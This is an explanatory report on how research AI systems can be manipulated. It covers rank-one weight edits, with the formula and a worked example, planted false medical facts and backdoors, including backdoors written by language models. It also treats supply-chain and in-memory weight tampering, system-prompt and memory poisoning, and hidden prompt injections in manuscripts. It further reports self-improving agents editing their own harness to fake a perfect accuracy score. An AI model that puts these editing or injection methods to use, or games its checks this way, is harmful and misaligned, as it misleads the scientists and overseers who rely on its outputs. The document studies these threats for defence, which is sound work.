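A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The first half of this block turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the key $k$. The second half, a matrix of weights $W$, turns the key into another list, the value $v=Wk$, which makes some next words more likely than others. Researchers often treat this matrix as a memory. After "Insulin is a common medication that treats", for example, the value should make "hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar)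 more likely.

An attacker who wants a certain key $k^*$ to produce a different value $v^*$ can replace $W$ with

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}$$

The expression in brackets is the gap between the value the attacker wants and the value the matrix gives now. Multiplying this gap by the transposed key $k^{*\top}$ produces a matrix, and dividing that matrix by the key's squared length makes $W'k^*$ exactly equal to $v^*$. The update is rank-one because every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

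In the smallest useful example, $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The attacker picks $k^*=(1,0)$ and $v^*=(0,1)$. The gap is $(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$ and the key's squared length is 1, so

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, as the attacker wanted. It still turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,1)$, because that key is at right angles to $k^*$. The output does change for a key that lies between the two. The original matrix left $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, whereas the new one turns it into $(0,1.4)$.

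Some spillover helps the attacker, because different wordings of a question tend to produce similar keys, but too much would damage unrelated answers. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many keys that barely overlap. Practical methods also reduce spillover by replacing $k^{*\top}$ in both places with $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$, where $C$ is a covariance matrix that describes how keys vary across ordinary text. This steers the change away from directions that common keys use.

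To make compound A look dangerous, an attacker could run its name through the model to find the key, then search for a value that makes "causes liver damage" the most probable continuation. The search uses gradients, as training does, but it adjusts only the value. The attacker would then use the formula to change the weights in one step.

### False medical facts

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in medicine. They edited a single MLP matrix, about 1.1% of a model's weights, to plant false biomedical facts. They used four open models of 6 to 8 billion weights and 1,025 facts. For each fact, they gave the model an unfinished sentence and compared the probabilities of a correct and a false ending before and after the edit. The false ending became much more probable and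 the correct one less probable, even when they reworded the sentence.

The false facts also appeared in longer answers. After the team edited GPT-J to link nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, with hyperglycaemia, the model described it as a treatment for hyperglycaemia in several contexts. Fine-tuning on the same false statements did worse than editing on every measure the team used, including how well the change carried over to related questions and how little it affected unrelated ones.

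The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change. This is expected because perplexity is an average over a large amount of text, very little of which concerns nitroprusside. A laboratory therefore can't use a general measure of language quality to find this kind of edit.

In a separate test, the team wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing examination and used them to edit Llama-3 8B. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of the questions. The team always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The figure counts all changed answers, and some may have changed from one wrong answer to another or from wrong to right, so the model's exam score probably fell by less than 36 percentage points.

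GPT-4o wrote the entries in the main test set, and a doctor who checked 50 of them found 47 fully consistent with the intended false statement. A larger limitation for research AI is that the models had to recall single facts from memory, whereas an agent ranking compounds A and B would also have papers about both. Five papers that contradict an edited association might outweigh it, or the association might lead the agent to discount them, and the study doesn't settle which. Han and colleagues do name a drug company promoting its own product as a possible attacker, so they had a case like compound B in mind.

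### From false facts to backdoors

These edits take effect whenever the subject comes up. A backdoor is harder to build because its trigger has to work across many different contexts, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That survey describes BadEdit, a method that treats the trigger as the key and the attacker's chosen output as the value. It worked on models as large as Llama-2-13B with little effect on their ordinary performance, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. A laboratory therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded.

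In all this work, human researchers chose which layer to change and which formula to use. In 2026 some of them began to leave those choices to a language model, which they call weight-space programming. According to *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Takehi and colleagues used this approach to stop a small model from getting stuck in reasoning loops, changing only 0.016% of its weights. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that Penha then had Google's Gemini plant a backdoor in the same model, so that it answered a harmless question about the weather with a reply chosen by an attacker.

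Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested the idea more systematically by giving five language models the weights of a target network and a written description of the desired backdoor. The editing models had no training examples and could not run the target. One target was a half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 that sorted news articles into four categories. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 of the target's weights, or 0.02%. The edited model put all 1,710 test articles containing the trigger into the wrong category the researchers had specified, while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Poisoned fine-tuning worked just as well but changed 99.84% of the weights.

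All five editing models backdoored a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. The attack now needs less expertise, at least for someone with access to the strongest editor. However, choosing one of four labels is a much simpler task than writing a persuasive report in favour of compound B.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made the edit smaller still. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model, changing about 0.0002% of the weights (a few thousand numbers) made the model produce a short marker word after a trigger. The search took 332 seconds. In the main runs, however, only eight of 18 models produced the marker, although two more did so after larger edits. An attempt to plant a longer output in Phi-2 failed even after 10,000 steps. The edit to another model, Phi-4-mini, raised its perplexity from about 33 to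 almost 11,000, which any user would notice. Whether a small edit works without obvious damage seems to depend heavily on the model and on what the attacker wants it to write.

Newer designs may offer another place to hide a backdoor. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an attack called BadEngram, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned. In one controlled experiment, the researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing this memory, which altered about 0.02% of the parameters.

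### From publisher to laboratory

The altered weights still have to reach the laboratory. The publisher of an open model saves the trained weights in several large files and uploads them to a repository, usually the one run by Hugging Face. The upload also includes a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into tokens and a chat template that puts each request into the format the model expects. The laboratory downloads the files, copies them to its own model store and perhaps adds an adapter. A server loads the weights into memory when the research agent needs them.

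The earliest place to replace a file is inside the publisher's organisation. RAND lists tampering with build and packaging processes among the routes for model manipulation. A change here is the hardest for the laboratory to notice because the altered file comes from the right account with the right name. At the repository, an attacker could replace the file using the publisher's stolen credentials, or upload a different model under a similar name.

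Instead of the publisher's files, many laboratories download a version that someone else has fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed to fit on a smaller machine. Anyone who makes such a version can also tamper with the weights, and has an innocent reason for the file to differ from the original. Compression might remove an earlier edit. When Tanveer rounded edited weights to four-bit precision, none of the tested models produced the full planted output. But whoever compresses a model can edit its weights afterwards. Han and colleagues add that laboratories often upload their own fine-tuned versions for others to use, which passes any alteration on.

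Once model files are inside the laboratory, anyone with write access to the model store can overwrite them. Attackers can also target the software that serves the model. In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool for AI agents. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* describes how a malicious website could take over the local server that runs the agent's model and attach hidden instructions to every message. The attack changed the chat template rather than the weights, but the user would still have seen the same model name. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) found no reports of exploitation as of 25 August.

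### Tampered models and ordinary malware

The best-known tampered model on a public repository was a demonstration. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using a rank-one edit to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, which made the original model. Their company, Mithril Security, has a Hugging Face listing that dates the file to July 2023. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it didn't disclose the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two announced what they had done.

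Huynh and Hardouin reported that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark was within 0.1% of the original's, and took this as a sign that benchmarks would hardly ever find such an edit. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful language, and an error about the moon landing had no reason to affect that. To find the edit, someone would have to ask about the moon landing, and no benchmark can include every fact that an attacker might want to change.

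Several malicious uploads have targeted the user's computer rather than the model's answers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release, with over 200,000 downloads, that included a script to install software for stealing passwords and other data. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. The file used Pickle, an old format for saving models, which can run any code when someone opens it. The upload had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the repository's scanners had flagged it.

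Both attacks targeted computers, using a model's name as bait. They matter here because code running on a laboratory's machine could overwrite the laboratory's models, though this happened in neither case. A scanner that looks for malicious code would miss an edited weight, because the edit only changes a number in a valid file.

An autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company later added that it had found no unauthorised package or code change in its software supply chain. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that the absence of a malicious package doesn't show that the intruder was unable to write one.

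As with deliberate poisoning, there is no confirmed public case of someone maliciously altering a shared model's weights to change its answers, though a successful edit would leave few signs.

### Changing weights in a running server

The model that answers the chemist runs from a copy of the laboratory's file in the server's memory, and an attacker can alter that copy even if the file is genuine. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights on an Nvidia platform and greatly raised the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

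The attacker needs a good deal of access first. They generally have to be on a network that reaches the server's data processing unit (DPU) or its baseboard management controller (BMC). The DPU is a separate chip that takes over networking and security work from the main processor, and the BMC is a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the server's memory, including the weights. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute.

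Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know about, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts CNN consulted, considered the findings credible but said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory without going through its processor. Nvidia's reply is compatible with Eclypsium's findings, which showed that this familiar route could be used to steer a model's answers.

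The protections help only if someone has turned them on, as Eclypsium itself said. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers a different attack, in which two research teams took control of a computer by disturbing the memory on its Nvidia graphics card. The attack works only when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default.

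Security research suggests that attackers could realistically gain this access. In an earlier Eclypsium talk, *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov presented a way to take over an Nvidia DPU as it starts up and attack the host server's memory from there. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities that the company's own team found in management controllers, along with nine working exploits.

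Damaging a model in memory is easier than steering it. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* describes GPUHammer, an attack developed at the University of Toronto that cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% by flipping a single bit. One bit can have this effect because, in a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Users would soon notice that the resulting model is useless. To make a model prefer one compound but otherwise behave normally, an attacker has to write carefully chosen numbers to the right places in memory.

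Someone who already controls a laboratory's servers could get the same ranking more easily by editing the system prompt or the stored file, but changing the weights in memory leaves the stored file intact. When the server restarts, it reloads the genuine weights, and the change disappears along with most of the evidence.

### What each check establishes

A laboratory can use four kinds of check between the publisher and the running model, and they answer different questions.

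A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a whole file, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The publisher calculates the hash and posts it. A laboratory that downloads the file repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they match, the laboratory has exactly the file that the publisher hashed. Han and colleagues proposed this check for medical models but acknowledged that nobody had validated it in large deployments.

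The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. Tanveer notes that an attacker who replaces the file can often replace a hash posted beside it. The laboratory should also hash the configuration, tokenizer, template and adapters, because an attacker can change the model's behaviour through any of them. It should repeat the check whenever a server loads the model, using a reference value that people with access to the model store can't edit.

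A digital signature shows where the hash came from. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and the laboratory uses the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. This check would catch an altered file published with an altered hash, if the laboratory got the public key from a trustworthy source. It would not have stopped PoisonGPT if a hurried user had accepted any valid signature, since the owners of the "EleuterAI" account could have signed their own upload.

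A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer's model was clean. A publisher can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data, and a dishonest supplier can sign a model that contains a backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security, because behavioural tests show how a file behaves but don't identify it. The advice is sound, but a laboratory that knows exactly which file it has still doesn't know how the model will rank A and B.

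A provenance record names the base model, the datasets, the training code, each later change and the person or organisation responsible, ideally with a hash for each file and a signature for each step. A laboratory starts with its own file and follows the record back through each parent, checking the hashes as it goes. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) argues for such a "model bill of materials" because a publisher's name doesn't reveal everything that went into a model. The G7 countries have also issued guidance on these lists. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the guidance covers models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties.

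Investigators can use a record to spot a missing link and to find other models that share a bad parent, but the record can't show that its entries are true or complete. In principle, a laboratory could repeat the training and compare the weights, but Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes an exact match practically impossible, and that retraining a large model would usually cost too much.

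Hardware attestation lets a laboratory check the machine that runs a model before sending it any data. When the server starts, a protected part of the processor hashes the software it loads, which can include the weights, and signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. The laboratory checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the values it expects. These checks can establish that genuine hardware loaded the expected software and model. They cannot rule out later changes to memory unless the hardware also keeps other devices and programs out of the protected memory, and a flaw in the chip could undermine the whole process.

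| What has gone wrong | File hash | Signature | Provenance record | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lookalike account offers an edited model | Catches it if the reference value comes from the real publisher | Catches it if the laboratory checks who signed | May reveal a missing or unsigned link to the original | Catches it if the expected value comes from the real publisher |
| An insider overwrites the file in the laboratory's store | Catches it if the insider can't edit the reference value | Catches it if the server checks at every load | Identifies the correct file but doesn't detect the swap alone | Catches it if the measurements include the weights |
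| The publisher's own model contains a backdoor | Misses it | Misses it | Helps only if it reveals a suspect dataset or supplier | Misses it |
| An attacker changes the weights in memory | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Helps only if the hardware also isolates the memory |

### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

Many laboratories use hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, so the laboratories have no model file to hash. Unless the provider offers attestation, they can check which model they are using only by testing its answers.

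The simplest test is to ask the model the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. Each time, the laboratory runs a fixed set of questions many times and saves the answers with the date, settings and version name. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, because a model's output is usually partly random. But if the model ranks A first in 90 of 100 runs in March and 70 of 100 in April, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce. Some providers also return the probabilities of individual tokens, which can reveal a shift before it is large enough to change the ranking.

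A laboratory can run a stronger test when a company hosts an open model. It can download the publisher's files, verify them, run its own copy and put the same questions to that copy and the hosted model. Before comparing the answers, it needs to know how much two unaltered copies differ, because hardware, numerical precision and a provider's hidden system prompt can all affect the answers. It can measure some of this variation by running the verified copy on two different machines and at two levels of precision.

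Tanveer's results show that a small comparison can miss an edit. He compared the original and edited versions of Phi-2 on eight fixed prompts, and both had the same most probable next token at every position. Their average KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical, was only 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that he fine-tuned in the same way, except for the random starting point, differed by 0.0566, about 3,770 times as much. The two measurements come from different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, a laboratory whose threshold allowed for that much innocent variation would have approved the edited Phi-2.

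More questions help, but if an edit affects only one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one. The laboratory should therefore choose questions close to its own work, such as comparisons of A with each of its rivals in several wordings. Even then, it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the questions.

A positive result is also hard to interpret. Providers update their models and change their system prompts for ordinary reasons, and sometimes move customers to a cheaper compressed version. If the provider has promised to keep a dated version fixed, a clear shift is good reason to ask what happened, but it doesn't show who made the change or whether it was in the weights.

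Attestation could give users of hosted models more direct evidence. In a paper on confidential inference (running a model inside protected hardware), Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory isolation and attestation of the running workload among the guarantees for a service provider to offer. A user would still have to know which measurement to expect. The user can calculate it from the published files if the model is open, but only the provider can supply it if the model is closed. In that case, a matching measurement shows that the server loaded the model the provider approved, which tells a user who suspects the provider very little.

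## Planted instructions in prompts, memory and documents

A model whose weights pass every check can still rank compound B first, because its answer also depends on the text it receives. An attacker can change that text by editing the laboratory's instructions or by planting new ones in a document the research agent will read.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, a paper about AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts, write the single stretch of text that reaches the model as

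$$X=s\,\|\,q\,\|\,T$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $q$ is the user's request and $T$ is the text that a program has extracted from a document. The sign $\|$ means that one piece follows another. Notes from memory join the same sequence.

Every token of the input $X$ passes through the same layers and weights. The chat template puts markers around the pieces, and developers train models to follow the system prompt over a document that contradicts it. This makes an instruction in a document less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. A language model receives both commands and data as text, whereas ordinary software can keep them apart. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness to the transformer, the design behind these models, and note that people have quickly found ways round each new defence. Gharami and colleagues cite tests of seven commercial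 services in which one clear sentence in the middle of a Word file could replace the summary the user had asked for.

An attacker gains most by changing the system prompt because it applies to every request. Suppose the laboratory uses its system prompt to make the agent score each compound out of 10 for potency, safety and ease of manufacture, and average the scores. Compound A gets 8, 9 and 4, an average of 7.0. Compound B gets 6, 5 and 9, an average of 6.7. An attacker then adds a line that doubles the weight of ease of manufacture. A's average falls to 6.25, B's rises to 7.25, and the agent recommends B.

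The attacker left the weights and the evidence unchanged, so a file hash would match and every citation would be genuine. The new line also looks like a choice a manager might reasonably make, so a colleague who read it could not tell it was manipulation without finding out who added it and whether they were authorised to. Cruder instructions can have very large effects, as the malicious prompt in the NIH study showed.

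### The change to Grok's prompt

A real case outside science involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

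xAI didn't name anyone or publish the altered line. It promised further checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, which implies that an insider was responsible. Grok's replies to users also attributed the change to a rogue employee, but they add nothing to the evidence because they came from the system whose prompt had been altered.

In an earlier case, in February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). The co-founder said the employee thought the edit would help. It still counts as manipulation under the definition used here because it was unauthorised, even if the employee meant well.

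People noticed the May change quickly because Grok's replies were public and wildly off topic. An instruction that applied only when a chemist compared A with B would not produce such odd replies.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. xAI now lists a public repository of prompts among its projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Published prompts let outsiders look for a suspicious line, but only if the published copy matches what the model receives. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a faulty update to code that ran before the model, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. That was an error and not an attack. However, Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that a sentence which xAI quoted from the prompt and blamed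 for the problem appeared nowhere in the published history. He put this down to xAI updating the repository by hand and recommended doing it automatically.

A laboratory should keep its prompts under version control, using software that records each change, who made it and who approved it. The harness should also save the full text it sends to the model for each ranking, or at least a hash of the fixed part. If the chemist doubts a result from March, a colleague can then compare the prompt behind it with the version approved at the time. A separate system has to keep this log, because anyone who can edit the harness could otherwise make it record the approved prompt while sending another.

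### Instructions saved in memory

A planted sentence saved to an agent's memory can reach the model again after the source document has left its input. For example, an agent might read a web page stating that the maker of compound B is the most reliable source on the disease, and save this as a note. The harness then adds the note to later requests without the page, so the sentence looks like the laboratory's own conclusion.

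Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to plant themselves in AI assistants' memory. These instructions were not aimed at scientists in particular, but a drug company has the same motive as any other company to have an assistant remember it favourably.

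The harness can make such notes easier to trace by storing each one with its source, date and the session that created it. It can also require a person's approval before saving anything from an outside document. When a ranking looks wrong, the simplest check is to run the same question with the memory emptied. If B leads only when the notes are present, someone can remove them one at a time until the ranking changes.

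### Tampering with the harness

The harness selects which search results reach the model, calculates scores and writes the log. An attacker who edits it could remove every paper on compound A's safety from the search results before the model sees the results. The model would then rank the compounds sensibly on the evidence it had, and inspecting the prompt and the weights would not reveal the tampering.

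*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested whether language models can spot edits of this general kind. Self-improving agents rewrite parts of their own harness, try the new version on a set of tasks and keep it if it scores higher. Some of their rewrites raise the score without improving the agent. In one example, two lines hidden among many harmless edits replaced the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0 just before the harness saved it.

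To build a test with known answers, the team took recorded harness changes from three such systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert pairs of edits. One edit in each pair broke a rule, for example by falsifying a record, leaving out required items or using data the agent was not allowed to see. The other was a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. In the first task (1,765 samples), the auditor saw the full change and had to say whether marked lines were tampering. In the second (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampered lines without any marking.

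| Auditor | Accuracy on marked lines | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits wrongly flagged | Cost of the search task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
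| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | – |

The fine-tuned Qwen found about as many tampered edits as Claude Opus 5, but only by flagging most of the harmless ones too, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Where tampering is rare, even the best auditors would tire their users with false alarms. If one edit in 100 were tampered with, an auditor with Opus 5's rates would raise about 11 false alarms for each real case it caught. That estimate is probably too high, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering and most routine edits don't.

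The auditors were also much worse at explaining what they had found. Opus 5 correctly named the type of broken rule on only 49.5% of the marked lines, so a laboratory would still need a programmer to interpret an alert.

Wang and colleagues then ran Luna, the cheapest of the good auditors, over the published records of five real systems. Luna flagged at least one edit in 84.6% of iterations for ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for DGM, 29.6% for ScientistOne and 18.3% for AFlow. ScientistOne is an automated research system, so its figure is the most relevant to science. These flags are not confirmed cases. With a false-alarm rate of 6.3% per edit, a change containing ten harmless edits would have nearly a 50% chance of at least one false flag. But Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases.

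More worryingly, in the two systems that ran for 80 to 100 iterations, some edits that Luna flagged within the first ten were still present in the final agent. A laboratory that audits only the latest change would not check those edits again.

A language model wrote the test edits, and the agents made the real ones while trying to raise their own scores, so no outside attacker was involved. A person who knew which auditor a laboratory used could shape an edit to get past it, so the 90.4% is best read as accuracy against an opponent who doesn't adapt to the auditor.

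### Hidden text in manuscripts

Outside authors can't edit a laboratory's prompt, but they can put instructions in a paper. A PDF stores text with its position, size and colour, and many extraction programs collect the characters whatever their colour. White text on a white background, or text too small to read, can therefore reach the model without the scientist noticing it.

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The instructions were meant to influence chatbots when reviewers upload a manuscript and ask for an assessment. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) reports 18 affected papers as of 7 July 2025, found by searching for the known phrases. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to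 recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three contained an outline for the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention.

The count is a lower bound because Lin could find only papers with a familiar phrase in their public version. Most manuscripts under review are not public, and an author could delete the text before publication.

In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* described a biomechanics paper that its publisher had retracted. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, had searched the preprint's PDF for a single common word and found an instruction inside a figure, in a tiny font that exactly matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was missing from the journal version.

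Some authors have argued that hidden prompts are traps for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't accept this, and the wording of the prompts supports him. They ask for praise, but a trap only has to reveal that someone used a chatbot, for example by making it review a different paper. He also noticed that many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. He classes hiding prompts as a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than fabrication and plagiarism.

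### Whether hidden prompts change reviews

Peer review is a good test case because the model gives a score that researchers can compare with and without the planted text, although the results of these comparisons disagree.

Collu and colleagues first added one of the prompts from the real preprints to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review each version five times. One paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, the other's stayed at 8, and every review still listed weaknesses. The test could not have shown much, because it used only two papers and their ratings were already high. Lin likewise found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism.

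Keuper (2025) found much larger effects in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper with no planted text, with two planted sentences asking for high scores, and with two asking for low ones. Keuper counted a paper as accepted if the model rated it "borderline accept" or better.

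| Model | Accepted, no planted text | Accepted, text asking for high scores | Accepted, text asking for low scores | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
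| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

The acceptance rate under attack has to be compared with the rate for the same papers without the attack. Mistral Medium accepted 100% of papers with the planted text and 99% without it, so the attack added one percentage point. For GPT-5 mini, it added 46 points. Human reviewers gave an accepting score in 43% of their reviews, and the prompt given to the models included the fact that the conference takes fewer than a quarter of submissions. According to the paper's abstract, many models accept over 95% of papers without any attack, but in the results only two of the ten do, although two more reach 94%.

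Mistral Medium already accepted 99% of papers, so text asking for high scores could raise its acceptance rate by at most one point. Text asking for low scores is a better test of the attacker's control because it works against the models' tendency to accept papers. With that text, acceptance rates for Mistral Medium and four other models fell to 0%.

The three models at the bottom of the table probably seem resistant only because they were bad at following instructions of any kind, like PMC-Llama in the NIH study. They often gave ratings that don't exist on the conference's scale, such as 4. A laboratory would have little reason to choose a model for this kind of resistance.

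In the main experiment, Keuper put the planted sentences directly before the extracted text. Hidden text in a PDF reaches the model only if the program that reads the file picks it up, which Keuper tested separately. ChatGPT and two common extraction tools picked up both white and tiny text. Google's Gemini website and a tool that worked from an image of the page did not.

Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger prompts and tested them on 26 rejected papers with GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts, which included markers meant to catch a particular model's attention, generally succeeded. They depended heavily on having the right markers for the model, but combining several prompts worked even when the attacker didn't know which model the reviewer used. Some authors' hidden prompts may therefore have had no effect, though anyone willing to experiment could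 have found better ones.

### Newer models and a trained defence

In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write the planted text. It wrote eight versions for each paper, and training rewarded the versions that most raised the score from DeepReviewer-14B, an open reviewing model. The team then tested the small model, without further training, on three commercial models and 300 papers.

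| Reviewer | Average rating, clean | Average rating, attacked | Rank correlation with real scores, clean | Rank correlation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.54 | 0.357 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5.24 | 7.41 | 0.365 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.255 | 0.215 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the model ranked the papers in the same order as their real scores, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The newer Gemini model was about as easy to manipulate as the older one, and its ratings under attack were almost useless for telling which papers were good. GPT-5.4's ratings moved much less, so newer models are not all equally vulnerable. None of the three models ranked the papers well even without an attack.

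The defence, also called SafeReview, alternates between training the reviewer and training the attacker. Each example for the reviewer contains a paper with planted text and two of the reviewer's own reviews, one written for the clean version and one written under attack. Training makes the reviewer more likely to produce the first review and less likely to produce the second. The attacker then trains against the improved reviewer, and the cycle repeats.

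On 1,286 papers, the undefended DeepReviewer accepted 30.1% of those that deserved rejection. Planted text raised this to 48.3%, and SafeReview training lowered it to 38.2%, undoing a little over half of the increase. A larger attacking model raised the figure to 56.4%, and SafeReview lowered it to 45.3%. On clean papers, the trained reviewer made slightly fewer mistakes than the original. A determined author still has a good chance of success against it. The team tested only computer science papers, and only planted text in the form of instructions.

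Their results suggest that unusually close agreement between ratings could help detect an attack. DeepReviewer gives each paper four separate ratings. In 140 papers where the defence worked, the attack had cut the typical standard deviation of those ratings from 0.88 to 0.09, and all four were often 6, the lowest accepting score. The text of the four reviews stayed as varied as before. A laboratory could run its ranking several times and inspect the sources if the results agree unusually closely on a debatable question. Such agreement wouldn't prove manipulation, because clear evidence also produces it.

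### Finding planted text in a document

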